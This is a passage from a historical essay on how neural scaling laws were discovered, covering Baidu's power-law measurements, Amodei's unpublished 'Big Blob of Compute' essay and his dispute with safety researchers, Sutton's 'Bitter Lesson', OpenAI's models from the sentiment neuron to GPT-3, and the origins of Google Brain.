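Amodei and colleagues wrote that the error falls as a power law, by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. In their measurements, the first tenfold increase cut the error by more than half and the second by about 40%. The improvement slowed, probably because they kept the network at 68 million parameters, and a network of fixed size eventually can't make use of more examples. On the full dataset, enlarging the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error from 10.59% to 7.73%.

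Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that his own experiments were simple. He added layers, trained for longer, or put in new data and repeated it fewer times, and saw "very consistent patterns". He called this "almost like beginner's luck", because his job was to build the best recogniser he could with plenty of data and GPUs, whereas a postdoc would have had to come up with a clever new idea. He didn't know that other researchers thought differently.

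*Deep Speech 2* supports Amodei's claim to have noticed scaling at Baidu. By December 2015, Baidu's team had measured how more data and larger networks affected errors, and reported that both reliably reduced them. But the paper was about speech, and Amodei told Patel that he too first assumed the pattern held only for speech or for a narrow class of models. He began to think it was general, the view he later became known for, after meeting Sutskever shortly before OpenAI started. Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", and Amodei then saw the same pattern with Dota and robotics.

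### Power laws in four fields

Baidu did the general study after Amodei had left. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets, starting in most cases with about a thousandth of the data and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on unseen examples, and recorded that error. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time across many chips.

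In every field the results fitted the same form:

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

Here ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^β, so halving the error requires k^β = ½, or k = 2^(1/|β|). With an exponent of −0.35, that is 2^2.86, or about 7 times the data, and with −0.07 it is 2^14.3, or about 20,000 times. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for the other tasks.

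| Task | What the researchers measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Loss | −0.350 | 7 times |
| Classifying images | Share of images misclassified | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Recognising speech | Characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | Tokens wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting text by character | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
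| Predicting text by word | Loss | −0.066 to −0.070 | 20,000 to 36,000 times |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, since halving a loss is different from halving the number of mistakes. The extrapolation also leaves out the floor that Hestness and colleagues expected every real task to have. None of their experiments had reached that floor, so nobody could tell whether halving the loss on text was possible.

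Language looked like by far the worst candidate for scaling. At an exponent of −0.066, ten times the data reduces the loss by 14%. A loss of 4 would fall to about 3.4, at which the model still typically assigns the right word a probability of only 1 in 31. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve significantly. Someone using this table in December 2017 to decide where to spend a large computing budget would probably have picked images or speech.

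Hestness and colleagues also found that a network's design made little difference to the exponent. Two quite different recurrent designs improved at almost the same rate as the data grew, and a better design only shifted the whole curve down. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that a recurrent network would have had a different slope from a transformer because it can't look far back in a text. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both can be right, because Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent networks with each other and tested no transformers on text. But anyone who took their finding as a general rule would have underrated the transformer, which was then six months old.

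The lines were straight partly because the researchers worked to keep them that way. When the larger language models began to do worse than the power law predicted, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, adjusted the training settings and closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, and later results have tended to support it. But a sceptic in 2017 could have argued that the line was bending and that the Baidu team had assumed it shouldn't.

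Theorists had derived power laws of this kind in the early 1990s, usually with much steeper exponents of −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues thought that a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who trained simple language programs on up to a billion words, appeared to show one. Baidu added evidence that the pattern held across fields. Labs had to measure the exponents because theory didn't supply them. Hestness and colleagues proposed using the curves to set accuracy targets and estimate the computing each would require. OpenAI later did much the same for its largest model, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most 10,000 times less compute, and made the prediction shortly after the main run began.

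### Why Baidu didn't make the bet

Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Ng's $100 million was more than three times what OpenAI spent on all its programmes in 2017, although his budget may have covered several years.

The lab's internal troubles are a better explanation. According to Big Technology, people at Baidu fought over who would control the technology and resources as the lab's work became valuable, and interference from powerful people in China led to an exodus of researchers. Ng declined to comment, so Baidu's side is missing. The profile also describes the team as crumbling by the time of the 2015 dinner where Musk recruited for OpenAI. It can't have collapsed completely by then, because Diamos and Sharan Narang, who both worked on *Deep Speech 2*, were still publishing from Baidu in December 2017.

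Even if Baidu's lab had stayed together, it might not have bet on language, because its measurements implied a need for so much text. Hestness and colleagues trained their word models on at most 40% of a dataset of roughly a billion words. Using 20,000 times as much text would have required several trillion words, and nobody could describe the benefit beyond a lower loss. Labs do now train on that scale. In early 2026, Amodei mentioned in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that pre-training uses trillions of tokens. In 2017, the figure would have seemed more like a reason to look for a better method, and Hestness and colleagues did point out that improving the exponent would bring immense gains.

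Data was also hard to get in speech recognition, Baidu's best field. Speech recognisers learned from transcribed recordings, and the lab had already gone to great lengths to get 12,000 hours of them. Text needs no transcription, because a language model learns to predict the next word, which is already in the document. Scaling exponents don't reflect this advantage, which matters a great deal once a lab wants a thousand times more data.

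The lab's purpose may also have mattered. Hestness and colleagues wrote about scaling as a way to improve products and plan hardware, and they made no forecast about general intelligence. Amodei gave Patel a similar explanation for why others didn't extrapolate. He said people were trying to solve the problem in front of them, so they were "looking vertically instead of horizontally". Someone who worked on robots saw too little data and concluded that scaling didn't apply, while Amodei looked at whatever data there was and saw the usual pattern. He added that his obsession with that pattern may have been random.

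Diamos did see the importance of the result. He told Big Technology in 2025 that it was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life, though by then its importance was easy to see. Baidu's researchers probably believed in their curves but did not believe that following them would lead to something more than better speech recognition. The measurements were public, so secrecy does not explain why they, or anyone else, lacked that belief.

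### The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis

After he joined OpenAI in 2016, Amodei set out the further belief in an internal essay called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI never released it, but the journalist Kevin Roose obtained a copy. In 2026 he published the first 10 of its more than 25 pages, the day before his book *The AGI Chronicles* came out.

Amodei argued that producing any intelligent behaviour mostly requires "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity". A rich environment and a training process then shape this mass to produce the desired behaviour. Most researchers in 2017 instead built separate systems for translation, speech, robots and games, and engineered a specific solution to each problem a system had. Amodei thought they were being too clever. Roose adds that Amodei was also impressed that animals with larger brains are usually smarter, other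 things being equal.

Amodei compared making an intelligent system to making a snowflake. Making a snowflake means filling a chamber with the right material, setting the temperature, pressure and humidity, and waiting, because nobody can assemble one from bits of ice. He gave each part of the comparison a technical meaning. These meanings match fairly well the factors that he said matter in scaling when Patel asked him in 2026 what the scaling hypothesis now was. He thought he had listed seven factors in the essay.

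| Factor, as Amodei recalled it in 2026 | Counterpart in the snowflake passage |
|---|---|
| 1. Raw compute | Enough raw material |
| 2. Quantity of data | Waiting long enough, which he glossed as "quantity of experience" |
| 3. Quality of the data, which must cover a broad range | None |
| 4. Length of training | Waiting long enough |
| 5. An objective that can keep scaling | The laws of physics |
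| 6 and 7. Normalization and conditioning | Temperature, pressure and humidity |

The snowflake passage includes a chamber large enough to hold the snowflake, which stands for the number of parameters. Amodei's later list leaves this element out. He may have been counting it under compute, or he may have forgotten it after eight or nine years.

The fifth factor concerns the objective, which is whatever training tries to increase or reduce. An objective can keep scaling if a model never runs out of room to improve on it. Two examples are predicting text and reaching a goal by reinforcement learning.

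Normalization and conditioning keep the numbers inside a network within a sensible range. Without them, the numbers can grow or shrink uncontrollably from layer to layer, and training fails. At Baidu, Amodei would have seen how much this mattered. He and his colleagues compared networks of different depths, all with 38 million parameters. Without normalization, going from seven layers to nine raised the error slightly, from 10.77% to 10.83%, but with normalization it lowered the error from 9.78% to 9.52%. A researcher who had tested only the networks without normalization could have concluded that deeper networks don't help.

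The essay holds up very well as a statement about scale, but it is much less specific about everything else. Amodei names no architecture in the thesis, the snowflake passage or the seven factors. He told Patel that the essay "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", since OpenAI and others were also working on robots, on reasoning as a separate problem and on reinforcement learning in games. If a game counts as a rich enough environment, self-play at Dota meets his conditions about as well as predicting text does, so a reader fully persuaded by the essay could have spent OpenAI's whole budget on games.

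This makes the dismissal of cleverness less sweeping than it sounds, because someone still has to pick the objective and the data, and much of the disagreement at OpenAI in those years was about those choices. Amodei said in 2023 that he had held an abstract view that predicting text had no limit, because a model has to solve arithmetic problems and follow what characters in a story believe to guess the next word. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, convinced him. His colleague Alec Radford showed that a model trained to predict text could do many other tasks after a little extra training.

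Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw "the scaling" in 2019, presumably in language models, he put its chances at about 50% and claimed only that this was far more likely than other people thought. He also admitted in the 2023 interview that he had misjudged what to do after GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020. He thought the model had captured most of the essence of language, so adding reinforcement learning might be a better use of effort than more pre-training, but pre-training kept yielding gains for longer than he expected.

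Roose suggests that Amodei's essay may have started the AI race, because it led OpenAI to scale up its language models. Several early employees told him that it had convinced them that scale mattered more than they had realised. Their accounts are decent evidence that the essay was influential inside the company, but Roose was promoting a book that features it prominently, and Sutskever had been arguing for scale since 2014. The idea was also older than both men's versions. The pseudonymous writer Gwern describes the scaling hypothesis as an old view that a few pioneers of neural networks held when computers were far too small to test it.

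### The dispute with safety researchers

Amodei used the same reasoning against some AI safety researchers. By Roose's account, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and others wanted to treat safety somewhat like computer security, by engineering elaborate protocols to keep models from going wrong. Amodei thought this was micromanagement. He preferred to get the high-level conditions right and let models work out for themselves what was safe. In most of the pages that Roose held back, Amodei argues with safety researchers about why their approaches were wrong.

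Amodei wrote that setting the right conditions is "your only leverage" over the shape of a snowflake. If an AI system's behaviour likewise grows out of training, nobody directly designs its planning or its goals, so engineers have no separate component where they could install a safety rule. Anyone who wants a safe system therefore has to work through the training objective, the data and the environment.

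The comparison with snowflakes is flawed because physics supplies the laws that form them, whereas people choose what a network is trained to do. A network may satisfy a badly chosen objective in ways that nobody wanted, and choosing conditions that reliably produce safe behaviour could be as hard as engineering it. Amodei seems to accept part of this. He told Patel in 2023 that "alignment and values are not guaranteed to emerge with scale", because a model that learns to predict the world learns facts, which don't determine what it should value.

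Some security measures also don't depend on knowing how a system works inside. A company can restrict what a program has access to and monitor what it does, whether engineers wrote it line by line or trained it on data. Amodei's argument counts against safety research that assumes a designer who understands each component, but much less against restrictions placed around the whole system. It is also hard to judge how fair he was to MIRI, whose published research agendas dealt more with the mathematics of idealised agents than with protocols.

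The dispute bears on whether outsiders could have done useful safety work. As early as 2017 or 2018, Amodei was claiming that safety researchers were wrong about how advanced AI would be built, and he was largely right. But in the published passages he argues from a general view of learning, which someone at MIRI could have considered and rejected without inside knowledge of OpenAI.

### When Amodei wrote it

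Roose dates the essay to 2017, just before GPT-1. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the essay. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so the essay can't both date from 2017 and follow the release. Later in the same interview, Amodei spoke of 2017 as the time "when Alec Radford was doing GPT-1", which may explain the confusion. He might have written the essay in 2017 or in the summer of 2018, or he might have started it in 2017 and revised it in 2018.

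The difference of a few months matters because GPT-1 was the result that convinced Amodei about language. If he wrote the essay before GPT-1, he was generalising from speech, Dota and robots, and deserves more credit than if he already had the first good evidence that the approach worked on text. A dated file or an email with the essay attached would settle the matter, but neither is public.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

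Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a similar view in March 2019 in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay on his personal website. He argued that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had each put their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off. The lesson is bitter because the breakthroughs came from search and learning on faster computers, and the researchers' expertise mattered little.

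Amodei regards his hypothesis and Sutton's as basically the same. His came first, though by less than Roose's "few years". The gap is about nine months if he wrote the essay when GPT-1 came out, and at most a little over two years if he wrote it at the start of 2017. Sutton's version was public, but only OpenAI's staff and people they showed it to could read Amodei's. Sutton argued from published history, so he needed no unpublished measurements. He was not entirely an outsider, though, because while a professor at the University of Alberta he had also worked for DeepMind since 2017, when it opened an office in Edmonton with him as one of its leaders.

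Sutton's essay explained why to expect computation to win but gave no recipe, while Amodei's listed the ingredients. Neither man singled out predicting text as the way forward, and they have since disagreed about it. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, told Amodei that Sutton was very sceptical of language models. Patel's tentative paraphrase of the objection was that the labs are scaling the wrong thing, because a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

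Amodei agreed that it is a puzzle why people learn language from far fewer words than models do. He answered that evolution has already shaped a person's brain, while a model starts from random numbers, so pre-training does part of what evolution did for people as well as part of what learning does. He guessed that the puzzle probably doesn't matter.

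## OpenAI's language models from GPT-1 to GPT-3

At OpenAI, the evidence for scaling up text prediction came mostly from Alec Radford. He got his first notable result by training a model on a large collection of Amazon reviews with four graphics cards. Three years later, OpenAI used more than 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-3.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million product reviews to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of text. After reading each byte, the network updated 4,096 numbers that served as its memory. To test whether these numbers were useful, the researchers ran the network over film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative, and fitted a simple classifier to the final numbers. The classifier was right 91.8% of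 the time on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat that system.

A cut-off on just one of the 4,096 numbers correctly sorted 92.3% of reviews from the film site IMDB as positive or negative, and using all 4,096 raised this only to 92.9%. When the researchers fixed that number at its positive value, the network wrote enthusiastic reviews, and at the negative value it wrote mostly complaints. The researchers had not trained the network to recognize sentiment. It presumably learned to do so because happy and angry customers write differently, so sentiment helps predict the next words.

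Sutskever later treated this as evidence for scale. In the podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, recorded around January 2020, he told Lex Fridman that the sentiment neuron appeared when the team enlarged the network from 500 cells to 4,000. He theorized that a small language model uses up its capacity on spelling and grammar, while a larger one runs out of syntax to learn and has to start learning meaning. The comparison would be strong early evidence, but Sutskever was recalling it nearly three years later, and the 2017 paper mentions smaller networks only as a way of choosing the design.

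At the time, Radford and colleagues were less sure that the method would scale. They tried it on about 600,000 Yelp reviews of businesses and found what they called a "capacity ceiling". Using 10,000 times as many labelled examples improved accuracy by only a little over 1%, and the result was slightly worse than a classifier that counts words and short phrases. They blamed this partly on having trained the model on product reviews, which contain little about hospitality or location. They suggested a better architecture, a larger network and a wider mix of text, and OpenAI tried all three over the next two years.

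A university group could easily have afforded the experiment. The network had about as many parameters as there were reviews, and the usual rule of six operations per parameter per byte gives roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training. Four consumer graphics cards, which cost about $1,200 each, did this in a month. The idea also had a partial precedent, which Radford and colleagues credited. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had pre-trained recurrent networks on unlabelled text and then adapted them to particular tasks.

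### The transformer and GPT-1

Google published the transformer two months after the sentiment neuron paper. Sutskever told Fridman that the transformer runs very fast on GPUs and, because it isn't recurrent, is shallower and easier to train. It therefore gives better results for the same amount of compute, which made it very important for a lab that wanted to scale. He didn't think its attention mechanism, which lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones, could be the main innovation, since attention had already existed for a few years.

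OpenAI's researchers adopted the transformer within a year of its publication. Nothing in the emails OpenAI's leaders sent to Musk suggests that they considered this a turning point. Radford's group appears to have switched because the transformer was better suited to work the group was already doing.

OpenAI announced GPT-1 on 11 June 2018 in *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*, which presents the method as a combination of "two existing ideas", transformers and unsupervised pre-training. The model had just over 100 million parameters. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, describes it as a transformer decoder with 12 layers. A decoder predicts each token using only the text before it, so it can learn from ordinary documents and write new ones.

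OpenAI first trained GPT-1 to predict text, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples for each task. The same model could learn to answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence implied another, tasks for which researchers had usually designed separate systems. It beat those systems on 9 of 12 benchmarks. Training took about a month on eight GPUs.

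GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text. Amodei recalled in his 2026 interview with Patel that it was literary text, perhaps a billion words. A year before GPT-1, Radford and colleagues had called it unrealistic to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy books to capture the exact sentiment of a product review. They were writing about models that get no further training, whereas GPT-1 was fine-tuned, which made up for much of the mismatch between its training text and its later tasks.

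OpenAI argued that unsupervised learning suits growing supplies of compute and raw data because it doesn't need labeled examples. It saw "hope" that such methods could lead to complex language understanding, and it wanted researchers to try larger and more diverse datasets. These expectations pointed in the right direction but were modest, and many researchers outside OpenAI could have agreed with them.

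### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. According to OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation and summarisation without training on those tasks. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it worried about malicious uses.

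The goal had also become more ambitious. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and others (2019) wanted a general system that could do many tasks without a labelled dataset for each one. For example, they had filtered the training text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French slipped through, and GPT-2 learned from it to translate a little between the two languages.

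Amodei told Patel that he saw this change firsthand. Earlier models that got better at predicting one kind of text didn't get much better at other kinds, and he thinks generalisation began only when models were trained on a broad sample of the internet. He remembered giving the model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data. It did this badly, but it had never seen that exercise before.

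GPT-2 was poor as a product. It answered about 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and scored 55 on a test of conversational question answering when the best specialised systems were approaching 90. Encouragingly, larger versions did better than smaller ones, and even the largest still underfit its training text, meaning that it hadn't yet learned everything it could from the data. A lab would spend millions of dollars on a successor only if it cared more about this improvement with size than about the scores themselves.

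Sutskever first told Fridman that GPT-2 had surprised him "a little", then took this back and called it "pretty amazing". He said that theory had predicted a big language model would write like this, but that seeing it happen was different. His amazement suggests he may not have been certain of the prediction.

### The scaling laws

By January 2020 OpenAI had measurements to go with the impression. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They used up to 23 billion tokens of Reddit-linked web pages and recorded how well each model predicted text it had not seen. Three formulas fit the results:

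$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the dataset and C the compute. N excludes the parameters that only store the vocabulary and token positions. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula applies only when the other two quantities aren't limiting the model's performance. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%, ten times the data lowers it by 20%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11% (10^−0.05 is 0.89).

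| Compute (PF-days) | Loss from the formula | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1 in 14 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1 in 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1 in 7 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1 in 5 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it, and the improvements look small. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

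They also found that the shape of a transformer hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The kind of network mattered more. Recurrent networks matched transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there was more preceding text to use. Baidu's finding about recurrent designs therefore didn't extend to the transformer.

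The formulas also implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" stated that "big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI followed this advice for GPT-3, but DeepMind later found that it gave models far too little data.

### GPT-3, far outside the measured range

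Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3 that May. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier model of the ordinary kind, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. The team trained it on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. The training compute was about

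$$6 \times (1.75\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{11}) = 3.15\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or roughly 3,650 PF-days. GPT-2 had taken tens of PF-days.

The next table compares GPT-3 with the largest models behind the scaling laws. The compute figure in the first column is an estimate and assumes that the biggest model trained for the standard number of steps. The second column concerns a problem that Kaplan and colleagues found in their formulas. If a lab follows their advice and adds data slowly, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows, so at least one of the formulas must fail by that point.

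| | Largest in the scaling-law study | Point where the formulas conflict | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | about 1 trillion | 175 billion |
| Tokens of text | 23 billion | about 1 trillion | 300 billion |
| Compute (PF-days) | about 14 | about 10,000 | about 3,650 |

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as any model in the study and used more than 200 times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues described the point of conflict as "many orders of magnitude away", but they also said their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and GPT-3 fell within that margin. By their estimate, the line could have flattened before it reached GPT-3, and they had no theory to predict whether it would.

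Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept following a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend. Their more important result concerned what they called few-shot learning, in which a user writes a handful of examples of a task into the prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. The team had thought it plausible that this ability would improve strongly with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test that.

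On the conversational test where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in the prompt and 85 with several. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with several, still below the best specialised systems. On TriviaQA, another factual test, it scored 71.2%, beating systems trained on the test's own questions. But it did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, and it struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

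Before GPT-3, one group of researchers concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". They noted that one recent model was twice the size of another but only 1.5% more accurate on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3, which was ten times larger than the bigger of those two models, beat the previous LAMBADA record by 8 percentage points without examples and by 18 with them. The group's inference was reasonable, but they based it on a single doubling and one test.

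### How sure the insiders were

Amodei has given the most direct answer, recalling that in 2019 scaling was "a 50/50 thing". In the same reply, he told Patel that he is now 90% confident of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. This suggests that the earlier 50% was also about where scaling would lead, and that he may have been much more confident that the loss would keep falling.

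If most researchers put the chance at 5%, someone who put it at 50% was far from certain but had real insight and good reason to spend some of a lab's money finding out. Amodei's description of his group as among the first to recognise scaling laws is compatible with this, though it sounds more certain than he says he felt.

Sutskever sounded no more confident in January 2020, the month the scaling laws paper appeared. When Fridman asked whether bigger models would keep giving better results in language, he answered "Probably". He agreed that larger versions were one direction to explore, then turned to a different idea, a model that chooses what to read instead of memorising random facts from the internet. He may have been protecting unpublished work, since OpenAI must have been preparing GPT-3 by then. He also said that deep learning had gone further every year, even though he and his colleagues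 had thought each year that it had reached its limit.

Radford and Brockman left less evidence of what they expected. Radford's expectations appear mostly in his papers, where he and his co-authors proposed larger networks and broader data but didn't forecast AGI. Brockman gave his clearest dated view in a January 2018 email, in which he named self-play as the credible path.

In their list of contributions to GPT-3, Brown and colleagues credited Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and called Sutskever an early advocate of scaling models of this type. They also thanked Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two safety researchers then or formerly at OpenAI, for early discussions of language model scaling. The list is good evidence of who held these views, but the team wrote it after the model had worked.

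"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and might already be hitting them. Among its reasons were that the training objective treats every token as equally important, and that a useful assistant has to pursue goals, not just predict text. It suggested learning the training objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding images, all of which labs have since done. The warning about limits came too early, as Amodei has since admitted about his own view at the time.

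### One bet or a series of steps

OpenAI's leaders may have foreseen the whole path and raised the money to follow it. Alternatively, a small group may have repeatedly run a cheap experiment, liked the result and asked for a somewhat larger budget.

The papers support the second version for language. Each one named a next step, and OpenAI took it.

| Model | Parameters | Compute (PF-days) | What the researchers wanted to try next |
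|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron, April 2017 | about 80 million | about 0.2 | Better architecture, larger network, wider mix of text |
| GPT-1, June 2018 | just over 100 million | about 1 | Larger and more diverse datasets |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | tens | Larger models, which Kaplan and colleagues expected to do better |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | about 3,650 | Human feedback, reinforcement learning, images |

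If a 2019 GPU performed 30 trillion useful operations a second and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, training cost roughly $12,000 to $240,000 for GPT-2 and $4 million to $9 million for GPT-3. These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and smaller test models. OpenAI spent $28.5 million on its programmes in 2017, so GPT-2 was a minor expense, and OpenAI could have stopped working on language models after it with little loss.

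GPT-3 was a much larger step. A bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and Brown and colleagues couldn't afford to train the model again. Instead, they estimated the effect on the benchmark results, which they judged to be small in most cases.

OpenAI could take this step because of money it raised in 2019. In March of that year, a month after GPT-2, it announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft supplied. At the speed assumed above, training GPT-3 would have taken about 200 days on the 600 chips OpenAI had in 2017, and about 12 days on the 10,000 GPUs in the supercomputer Microsoft announced in May 2020.

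The investment supports the first version of the history, because it was out of proportion to OpenAI's language results at the time. Microsoft committed $1 billion six months before the scaling laws paper came out, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2. The cap on returns of 100 times the investment implies that the people who set it thought such returns were possible. By the estimate above, the GPT-3 training run cost less than 1% of the $1 billion.

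But the money was a bet on compute, which OpenAI didn't have to use for language models. Its founders had wanted a for-profit company since the summer of 2017, before GPT-1 existed, when their main evidence for the value of more compute was the Dota bot. In 2019 OpenAI was still working on Dota and the robot hand. If GPT-2 had disappointed, the same computers could have trained game-playing agents. So the leaders made one large commitment to scale for fairly general reasons, and the language researchers found out what to use it for through a series of much smaller experiments.

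These experiments can be described as steps, but they weren't automatic. GPT-2 and the discouraging result on LAMBADA were both public, yet only OpenAI made the hundredfold jump. It had the money and had seen the scaling curves before anyone else, and several of its senior people were already inclined to believe that bigger models would be better. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, because all of them favored the jump.

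### How far ahead OpenAI was

Any estimate of lead time depends on when the field caught up. Early 2021 is a reasonable date for specialists. In February 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reported on a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling. Several expected the trend to continue with much larger models. The wider public did not catch up until ChatGPT was released nearly two years later.

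| What OpenAI got right | Earliest good evidence from OpenAI | Rough lead | Earlier work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale in general | Sutskever's email of July 2017 | 3½ years | Sutskever's own talk in 2014, when he was at Google |
| Scale in language models | GPT-2 in February 2019, scaling laws in January 2020 | 1 to 2 years | Baidu's power laws, December 2017 |
| Architecture | GPT-1, June 2018 | None over Google | Google's transformer, June 2017 |
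| Predicting text as the route | GPT-2, February 2019 | About 2 years | Dai and Le's pre-training, 2015, with a narrower aim |

OpenAI's lead was longest on scale in general, but that lead was also the least specific. OpenAI was a quick follower on architecture. Google researchers had trained a decoder-only transformer on Wikipedia articles a few months before GPT-1. GPT-1 came out four months before Google's BERT, the pre-trained transformer that most researchers took up first. OpenAI also soon applied the design beyond language. Its 2020 paper *Image GPT* explains that OpenAI deliberately reused GPT-2's architecture to model pictures and accepted that this would take significantly more compute than methods designed for images.

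The hardest date to establish is when OpenAI's researchers foresaw the route to modern AI. In April 2017, Radford and colleagues argued that ordinary language modelling was enough to learn high-level concepts, and counting from then would add nearly two years to the estimate of their lead. However, they claimed only that it produced useful representations of text, and OpenAI's leaders were telling Musk about self-play at the time. Even in January 2020, Sutskever told Fridman that building AGI would take deep learning plus some other ideas, including self-play.

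## Google Brain: the research without the concentrated investment

Google was training very large neural networks years before OpenAI existed. Its researchers invented the transformer, and it had far more chips than OpenAI, but OpenAI was still the first to build a model like GPT-3. Google Brain, the deep learning group that Google started in 2011, had people who believed in scale from the beginning, so it is puzzling that Google didn't use a large share of its AI computers to train one language model.

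### Scale as the first goal

Andrew Ng, who later ran the Baidu lab that hired Amodei, started Google Brain while he was a professor at Stanford. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (2024), Ng recalls that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known neural network researchers, advised him in about 2008 to invent algorithms and not to bet on scaling. Ng ignored the advice because of small experiments his students had run. He was most persuaded by a chart from Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, which showed a range of models becoming more accurate as they got larger. He presented the chart in 2010, and he calls it the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain and made scaling its first goal.

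The networks behind the chart were tiny. Each had a single layer that learned visual features from unlabelled pictures, and "larger" meant more features. In the paper that Coates, Lee and Ng published on this work in 2011, their best score on a test of sorting small photographs into ten categories was 79.6%, which they got with 4,000 features and one of the simplest methods they tried. Ng was writing 14 years later, but he acted on the chart at the time, which makes his account more credible than most recollections of this kind.

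Jeff Dean, an engineer who had built much of Google's search infrastructure, reached the same view separately. He said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (2026) that he wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks on parallel computers, and had always thought neural networks were the right idea but needed far more computing power. When he ran into Ng in a Google kitchen and heard that Stanford students were getting good results in speech recognition, he told Ng they should train really big networks. The group's motto for the next six or seven years was "bigger model, more data, better results".

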